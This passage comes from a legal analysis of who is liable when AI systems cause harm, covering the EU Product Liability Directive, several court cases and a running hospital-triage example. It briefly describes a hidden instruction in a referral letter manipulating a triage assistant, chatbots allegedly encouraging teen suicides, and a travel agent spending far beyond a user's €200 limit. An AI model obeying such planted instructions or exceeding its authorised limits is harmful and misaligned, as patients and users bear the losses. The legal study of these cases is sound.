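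The Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions don't apply to this claim. If C took reasonable care and the nurse had no reason to doubt the ranking, the patient will generally have no fault claim against C, though he may still have a claim against S under the Directive. If the assistant instead ranked him as urgent and the nurse overlooked the ranking, only C is likely to be liable. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed fault claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it, and European lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

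C can fall under the Directive in several ways. It becomes a manufacturer if it sells S's assistant as "C Triage" or develops a system for its own use, which Article 4(10)(c) expressly covers. The tax adviser in Januschewsky's example is not a manufacturer because she uses somebody else's product. C can also become liable if it substantially modifies the assistant and puts the new version into service. Article 4(18) takes the threshold for a substantial modification from product safety law where that law sets one, so uncertainty about the AI Act's threshold could carry over into compensation claims.

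If C retrains the assistant that far, C can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it hadn't changed. Nothing in Article 8(2) releases S from liability for a defect already in the assistant when S sold it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, S stops being the provider of the modified system. The Directive's approach seems better, because C can't repair S's mistakes and the patient shouldn't lose a solvent defendant because of C's retraining.

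### Harm outside the Directive

Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Compensation for injury includes the resulting lost earnings and care costs, so the patient's whole €500,000 qualifies. Whether he is also compensated for pain and suffering depends on national law.

Purely financial losses aren't covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its agent. Discrimination and invasion of privacy aren't covered by themselves either. If the assistant ranks women's symptoms as less urgent and a woman suffers heart damage as a result, she can claim for the damage, but if she only waits two hours longer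 than a man would have, she has to rely on other law.

The Directive gives businesses almost no right to compensation, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. If the assistant corrupts C's records or damages its reputation, C has to rely on its contract with S or on national law.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If S builds such software into the assistant, S is liable for its defects and has no recourse against the developer under the Directive. A company that publishes model weights for free may not qualify, because "commercial activity" includes products supplied without charge. Januschewsky would not apply the exemption to a free tool on a company's own website, but isn't certain. The recitals also describe open-source licences as ones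 that let anyone run, change and redistribute the software. M may therefore lose the exemption if its licence prohibits medical use, even though that is the use that hurt the patient.

Claims also expire. Under Article 16, the patient has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm. This helps him against M, since he may not learn that M exists until his case against S is under way. Article 17 normally ends all claims ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

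### The position in December 2026

Governments have until 9 December to adopt national laws, and many will miss the deadline. The table starts from the August count in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) and adds Januschewsky's later news from Germany and Austria.

| Last known stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
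| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Slovakia and the Netherlands were also aiming for the autumn, so the first row may be incomplete. Austria will almost certainly be late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

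The European Commission can take legal action against governments that miss the deadline, but the process is slow. In September, its first step against many countries that had missed deadlines for other directives was to send formal letters giving them two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). In the meantime, a patient in a late country has to rely on the old national statute, under which S can dispute whether software is a product.

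National laws will also differ in ways that affect M. Finland plans to continue excluding the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany still allows it for most products. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this omission.

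The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, while the old rules covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

The dividing line between the old and new rules is harder to apply to software than to physical goods. If S supplied the assistant to C in November 2026, the old rules apply even if the accident happens in 2028. Routine updates don't change that. But if an update substantially modifies the assistant, under the recitals the result counts as a new product from the day of the update, and the new rules apply. It is less clear which rules apply if S offers the same online service to another clinic in January 2027. The amended AI Act expressly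 extends its exemption for existing systems to later copies of the same design, but the Directive has no equivalent provision. The second clinic's patients would have a good argument that their clinic received a new product, and S would reply that it had been running the same one since November.

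## Whom have courts held responsible for AI outputs so far?

No court has yet applied the EU's new product liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026. The existing cases rest on older law about careless statements, discrimination, defective products, defamation and copyright, and most haven't produced a judgment. In the United States, a defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A claimant who gets past this stage may continue the lawsuit but hasn't yet proved anything.

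| Case | Defendant's place in the chain | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada) | Deployer | Decision on the merits, 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (US) | System provider | Judge let claims proceed; hearing on group treatment in March 2027 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US) | Application maker, and Google as alleged component supplier | Judge let claims proceed in 2025; parties agreed to settle in 2026 |
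| Two publishers against Google (Germany) | Model provider and system provider in one | Interim injunction, May 2026 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | The same | First judgment on the merits, November 2025 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (US) | The same | Parents sued in August 2025; OpenAI denies liability |
| *California v. OpenAI* (US) | Developer testing its own models | State sued in November 2026 |

### Air Canada's chatbot

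After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, as long as they did so within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

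Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. He treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone who owes the listener a duty of care carelessly makes a false statement, and that the listener suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

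The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". (Those words are the tribunal's description of Air Canada's position, though later commentary, including Schneier's, attributes them to the airline.) He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. Air Canada also pointed to the correct information on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

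The tribunal decided the case against Air Canada on the merits, but the decision settles little about the liability of others in the supply chain. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and nobody asked whether a supplier should reimburse it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a properly documented disclaimer would have protected it. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

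C couldn't blame the triage assistant as a separate party either. But the patient would need a different claim from Moffatt's, because he never saw the ranking and so didn't rely on it. A claim for careless treatment would suit him better.

### Workday and the job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, the provider, rather than the employers.

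US laws against workplace discrimination apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them towards an interview. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés in an office. The federal agency that enforces these laws had argued for a similar reading, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

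Lin used a spreadsheet as an example of this theory's limit. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

She also considered what would happen if vendors were exempt. A vendor might know that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers who use it don't. Apparently nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers didn't intend to discriminate and the law wouldn't cover the vendor.

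Lin asked which function the employer had delegated, whereas the joint-employer tests in labour law depend on how much control one firm has over another's workers. She even counted the employers' apparent lack of tight control over Workday's tools as a reason to hold Workday liable, because the employers' liability alone might not be enough to keep the tools lawful. Workday would be liable in addition to the employers, who can't escape liability by delegating. Lin didn't address how Workday and the employers would share a loss.

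Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claim that it discriminated on purpose. The rest of the case is mainly about disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed even for people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). She also allowed a claim that the software picks up indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

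The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for a class action in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed this in November and also asked Judge Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

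Workday's main argument against a class action also concerns who is responsible. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. If Judge Lin agrees, applicants might have to sue one at a time, and few would do that over a single rejected application.

Individual cases would also be hard to prove. According to the plaintiffs, cited in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or one for about 7.6 per cent of applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row. Among millions of applicants,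 this would happen to many people without any discrimination, and applicants also differ in how employable they are. The judge let Mobley's claim proceed on the basis of his own record, but he would need statistics about groups to prove it at trial.

The agent theory fits S quite well, because ranking patients is traditionally a nurse's job and C has partly given it to software. But the theory doesn't transfer directly, because Lin relied on laws that expressly mention agents. Kaplan, an arbitrator at JAMS, expects claimants to use the case to pursue more of the outside businesses that influence a workforce.

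### Character.AI and Google

The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* were further up the AI supply chain. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

Her case against Google was based on the app's history. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in 2024 it licensed the company's model and rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

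In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Under the US component-parts doctrine, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into a product and the integration made that product defective, causing the harm. Otherwise the supplier isn't liable. The usual justification is that liability would force it to investigate every product its customers build, even though those customers are already responsible for their own designs.

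The court held that Google wouldn't be a component supplier merely because the app's maker had used similar technology Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing services. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led the boy to read too much into its messages.

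The finding on substantial participation seems weak to me. The court relied heavily on the cloud services, but renting out computers is different from helping to build a model into an app. The court itself cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker hadn't participated enough.

The court also let Garcia proceed on the theory that Google aided and abetted the app's maker, which required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. For knowledge, the court relied on allegations that Google's staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA. If a model provider's safety research can later count as knowledge of what is wrong with a deployer's product, the provider has a reason to do less research, much as a franchisor has a reason not to look too closely at its outlets. A court could reduce this problem by also considering what the provider did about its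 findings. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the judge couldn't do so at this early stage.

Google said that it "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI's app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No court decided whether that was true. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Dawn reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. It also reported that the terms were not public, so it is unknown how much Character.AI paid and how much, if anything, Google paid.

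### Base models as component parts

Goldman fears that the reasoning in *Garcia* could make anyone who supplies a language model strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. Model providers might then sell only their own finished products. However, the doctrine makes a supplier liable only if it provided a defective part or substantially participated in a defective integration. But if a humanlike manner is a defect, most models behind today's chatbots have it, so requiring a defective part would exclude very few suppliers.

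In the triage example, M would be liable under the doctrine if its model was defective and the defect caused the missed heart attack. It wouldn't be liable if the model was sound and S had cut the jaw pain out of the nurse's note, unless M's engineers had worked with S on how to shorten the notes, because M would then have participated in the faulty integration. Under the EU's new Directive, which has no separate ground for participation, M would be liable only if its component was defective. A US court could therefore hold M liable for bad advice on integrating a sound model, which gives M some reason to offer less help, even though it may be the only firm that knows how well the model works with shortened notes.

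A US court would also have to decide whether the ranking is part of a product. In *Garcia*, the court treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The patient would therefore have a stronger claim about how S's software shortened the note than about the words on the nurse's screen.

Fine-tuning adds another possible defendant. Suppose a specialist firm, F, trains M's model further on hospital records and sells the result to S. F is then a component supplier to S, and M to F. If F's records wrongly labelled jaw pain as harmless, F supplied a defective component and M probably didn't. If M's model was already poor at recognising heart attacks and F's training made it slightly worse, both may have contributed. An expert would then have to compare the two versions on the same notes, which is possible if somebody has kept both.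 It is less clear what the comparison would prove if F's training changed many behaviours at once, so Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can separate the contributions.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the same doctrine to propose factors for courts to weigh at three stages: programming, fine-tuning and implementation. They are

- each firm's relative expertise,
- the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient,
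- the context in which the system is used,
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and
- how much each firm contributed to the harmful outcome.

If the fault lies in mislabelled hospital records, nearly all of these factors point to F, which chose the data, knew their purpose and could easily have checked them. The factors are less helpful if the fault is a weakness in the base model that F could have found by testing, because M could fix it once for every customer, but F knew that the model would rank patients. The list includes no method for dividing responsibility by percentage when the factors conflict in this way.

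### Google's AI Overviews

When one firm fills most of the roles in supplying an AI system, a court doesn't have to divide liability between suppliers. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams.

German courts had treated search engines as indirect participants in harm done by other people's websites, liable only once someone had notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why a Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews. The summaries organised the material in Google's own words. They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, and the article they cited first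 didn't mention the publishers. Protecting Google would also have left the publishers without an adequate remedy, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over statements those websites had never made.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court said that readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the summaries contained no hint that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer. After the ruling, Google repeated its argument, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

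A clearer warning might have weakened part of the court's reasoning. But only Google's users could have checked the summaries, and the harm fell on the publishers. The patient is in the same position as the publishers, because only the nurse could have questioned the ranking. Her ability to check may affect how she, C and S divide the loss, but it did not protect the patient.

The ruling forbids Google from repeating most of the contested claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it doesn't award damages. Two of the publishers' complaints failed. The court didn't decide whether Google would have been liable without a warning, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

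Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for its AI system's output. He cites a Hamburg case about a chatbot's fabrication, a Hamm case based on competition law that can still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, and a Frankfurt case in which the court accepted such liability in principle. PPC Land notes that the Frankfurt court dismissed the claim because the summary wasn't false. The courts seem to agree on the general direction, but the Federal Court of Justice could still change it. In Canada, the musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender, and Schneier reported in June that the case was continuing.

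The Munich court emphasised that Google alone controlled its algorithms. S wouldn't have sole control if it built a similar feature on M's model. S would probably still be responsible for an answer it presented as its own, but the ruling doesn't show whether M would be responsible too.

### Three cases against OpenAI

*GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided in November 2025 by another chamber of the same Munich court, addressed who is responsible for an output that a user requested. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held OpenAI responsible and rejected its argument that users produced the outputs and should answer for them. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the models, and that the short prompts didn't supply the lyrics. This was a decision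 on the merits, although OpenAI could appeal.

Under the same reasoning, a court could reach a different result when the user contributes more. If someone pastes in half a song and spends an hour getting around the system's safeguards, the output is harder to attribute to OpenAI alone. The nurse's note was closer to GEMA's simple requests, because she only described a patient and S's software supplied the ranking.

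*Raine v. OpenAI* may test how far a user's conduct protects a provider. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, that its design was defective, and that OpenAI was negligent. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued, among other things, that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. If a court reaches this defence, it will have to decide whether a provider should expect a vulnerable teenager to ignore its terms.

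The State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after cyberattacks allegedly involving the company's AI agents. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues' *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case could clarify what a developer owes to outsiders while testing a model, before any customer has built a product on it. It is less likely to show how M and S should share a loss, because the state alleges failures only by OpenAI.

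### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred the kind of defence that Rivers saw in Air Canada's argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law would cover M, S, C and the nurse, so none of them could argue in their defence that the assistant had made its own decision. But it expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. M could still argue that nobody could have foreseen how S would use the model, and S could still blame M. A defendant may even be able to make much the same argument as the barred defence by saying that nobody could have predicted the output.

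The law contains no method for setting each party's share. Once the shares are set, California's general rules apply. In an ordinary negligence case, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as earnings and care costs, but each owes only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose the accident happened in California, and a jury assigned 20 per cent of the fault to M, 50 per cent to S and 30 per cent to C. If S was bankrupt, the patient could still collect his entire €500,000 from C or M. If the jury had also awarded him €100,000 for pain and suffering, he would get only €50,000 of it, because C and M don't have to pay S's half.

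### The position in English law

English law starts from a similar position without a special statute, because an AI system isn't a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement of July 2026 applies ordinary negligence law to the firms and people involved. It is more lenient towards makers of general-purpose models than towards careless users and makers of specialised applications.

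The consultation draft explains that much depends on the kind of loss. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports that a party is liable in negligence for purely economic harm only if it has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other party, which usually involves a contract. This restriction doesn't affect the patient, because his injury is physical. It would affect C if C lost income because the assistant wrongly turned away paying patients. C could rely on its contract with S, but would probably have no claim against M because they have no contract.

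Under the draft, a chatbot's false statement can also lead to liability for negligent misrepresentation or defamation. An English court could therefore reach the same results as in the Air Canada and Munich cases, although the defences differ. The draft is more favourable to M than *Garcia*. An English claimant suing in negligence would have to show that M could foresee the harm and was careless. The UK's Consumer Protection Act imposes strict liability for physical harm from defective products, but it probably doesn't cover stand-alone software like the triage assistant, whereas the judge in *Garcia* let strict product liability claims over an app proceed. David McIlwaine, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks English courts may develop presumptions to help claimants prove causation, as the EU has done by legislation.

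### What the cases have in common

Courts have so far been unwilling to let a company treat its AI system as a separate party. They have also given little weight to the argument that a member of the public should have checked the output. In both *Mobley* and the Munich case, the judges were influenced by the concern that nobody might otherwise be held responsible for the harm. That concern is a weaker argument for holding M liable, because the patient can usually sue S or C.

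Only *Moffatt* and *GEMA* produced decisions on the merits, and no court in the seven cases has divided a loss between two firms. Settlements make the public record less informative, especially about suppliers. A company in Google's position has a reason to settle the cases that would reveal most about supplier liability, because a ruling that it supplied a defective component could encourage claims over every product built on its models.

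The defendants are also mostly companies that claimants could easily identify. Moffatt used Air Canada's website, Mobley created accounts on a Workday-branded platform, and the publishers found the false claims on Google's own page. Claimants may know nothing about a supplier further up the chain, and suing it adds expense when a solvent company is already a defendant. The lack of judgments against such suppliers is therefore weak evidence that the law protects them.

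The patient would probably claim against C first for the same reason. He knows the clinic, and its duty to treat him carefully is well established. If C paid him the €500,000, any dispute with S and M would be about whether C could recover any of that money from them, and their contracts might settle that before a court considered who had caused the accident.

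## What does the end user answer for?

Suppose C has to explain why the nurse, the last person who could have stopped the accident, accepted the ranking. How much the law expects of a user, and who pays when she doesn't meet that standard, depends on whether she is an employee, an independent professional or a private person.

### An employee, a professional and a private person

C normally answers for the nurse because she does C's work, with software C bought and on a shift C organised. The personal risk to her is losing her job or her licence. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), English courts would ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support her conduct, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. Accepting output without proper oversight, or using a tool she didn't understand, would count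 against her.

If it was reasonable for the nurse to rely on the assistant, she wasn't negligent, so C isn't liable for any negligence by her. C might still be liable under its own duty to the patient.

A doctor or lawyer who practises alone has no employer to pay for her mistakes. She owes her patient or client her own judgment, so she can't defend herself by saying the chatbot was wrong if a competent colleague would have checked its answer. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. But a professional may also be negligent for ignoring AI. If software finds tumours reliably, a radiologist might need a good reason not to use it.

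A private person has no professional duty to check AI output and generally answers only for her own fault or deliberate misuse, for instance if she publishes a chatbot's false accusation against a neighbour. She also has no deployer's duties under the EU AI Act when her use is personal and non-professional. If she is harmed, her own carelessness may reduce her compensation. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the English taskforce's examples of such carelessness, which are ignoring a system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. Under English law, a defence based on her carelessness can't remove liability altogether.

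### Can users catch the mistakes?

A duty to check is useful only if people can carry it out. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

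In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

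In the published counts, the AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting everything it told them. They caught 31 of its mistakes but stuck to their own wrong answer 61 times when the AI was right. A rule that punishes users only for trusting the AI when it is wrong could lead them to reject its correct answers more often. However, exam questions leave out much of what a clinician can observe. The nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if nobody has typed it in.

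Experience helps less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
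|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a clinic would presumably not keep a product that was wrong so often. A more accurate product would make fewer mistakes, but its users would also have more reason to stop checking for them.

Training doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave some of them advice containing deliberate errors, and those physicians did significantly worse than the ones who received correct advice.

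In an experiment with pathology professionals, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice, while people who reported more experience relied on it less. C controls both factors in the triage example, because it decides who works in the emergency room and how many patients they see. If C leaves one nurse to do the work of three, it shouldn't be able to treat her review as a full safeguard.

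### Lawyers and invented court cases

A lawyer can check a chatbot's answer more easily than the nurse can, because anyone can look up whether a cited court decision exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

The warning didn't stop others. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed an estimated 712 decisions about such material by the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 the total had passed 2,000, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Lawyers were also using AI much more, so the growth doesn't show that sanctions have no effect, and nobody knows how many lawyers now check their citations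 because they fear a fine.

The penalties can be substantial. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case over one lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge seems to have distinguished between signing a document and having a fair chance to check it. The same distinction would help a nurse who had only seconds to review a ranking.

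Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90 per cent of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, and argues that AI companies shouldn't promise more in their marketing than their disclaimers allow. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent even in specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents.

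Pfefferkorn also counted 160 US cases in which people without a lawyer had filed such material. These people are private users, but they owe duties to the court once they file something. A rule requiring them to check like lawyers would be hard on people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator takes the impact, which protects the technology's reputation instead.

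One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that looking only at those mistakes hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators.

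The nurse could easily become a moral crumple zone. S's software cut the jaw pain out of the note, C put her on an overcrowded shift, and the record shows only that she clicked "accept". Vicarious liability protects her from most of the financial consequences, but not from a disciplinary hearing. A doctor in independent practice has less protection, and may have had no more influence over the software.

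The main objection to relieving users of responsibility is that their checks do catch mistakes. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected wrong advice in about two-thirds of the cases where their own judgment had been right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how much people over-rely on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. The link to accountability gives some support to keeping a duty to check, since a nurse who answered for nothing might check less.

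But giving the nurse a duty need not excuse anyone else. Under the EU's new product liability rules, her carelessness wouldn't reduce what S owes the patient, and the Munich court was not persuaded by Google's argument that users could check its summaries. The nurse's duty should also depend on what she could have noticed. If the screen showed the whole note and she had five minutes to read it, missing the jaw pain may have been careless. If it showed only a ranking and twelve people were waiting, most of the responsibility lies with S for its design and C for its staffing.

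### Deliberate misuse

A user who intends harm is in a different position from a tired nurse. Courts may find that a deliberate wrong breaks the chain of causation, meaning that the law no longer treats an earlier party's conduct as a cause of the harm. If a hospital worker with a grudge enters false symptoms so that an enemy has to wait, he is responsible for the injury, and S's assistant responded correctly to the information it was given.

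Misuse is less likely to break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and somebody should have prevented it. Lavy and colleagues conclude in their English statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI system was obviously dangerous, or the firm could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the firm to be liable.

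Suppose people learn to hide an instruction in a referral letter that makes the assistant rank them as urgent. Someone with a sprained wrist does this, so a man with a heart attack waits longer. S has a good defence if nobody had thought of the trick before. But if clinics had reported it for months and S could have blocked it in an afternoon, S should be liable along with the person who hid the instruction. That person may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so S's liability could decide whether the man with the heart attack gets any compensation.

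M's position depends on what it can still do. If M runs the model, sees the same hidden instruction arriving from many clinics and does nothing, it comes close to the second exception. If S instead runs a downloaded copy, M can do little more than warn S.

Regulation partly reflects the same division. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that relatively little of the AI Act addresses malicious misuse, while the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it. M may therefore have promised more precautions than the Act specifies, and a claimant could cite that promise as evidence of what M knew it should do.

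### When an agent buys the wrong thing

A user gives an AI agent an instruction, and the agent decides how to carry it out. Suppose the nurse, now at home, asks an AI travel agent to book her a return flight to Lisbon for no more than €200. It buys a non-refundable ticket for €1,400. She can still fly, but she has paid €1,200 more than she agreed to.

The law could treat the purchase as if she had clicked the button herself. The airline received an ordinary order, so it could keep the money. Reed and colleagues note that a model law on automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, takes this approach. It makes the user responsible unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The airline couldn't tell that €1,400 was too much for her. If the agent had bought nine seats on the same flight in her name, the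 airline probably should have noticed.

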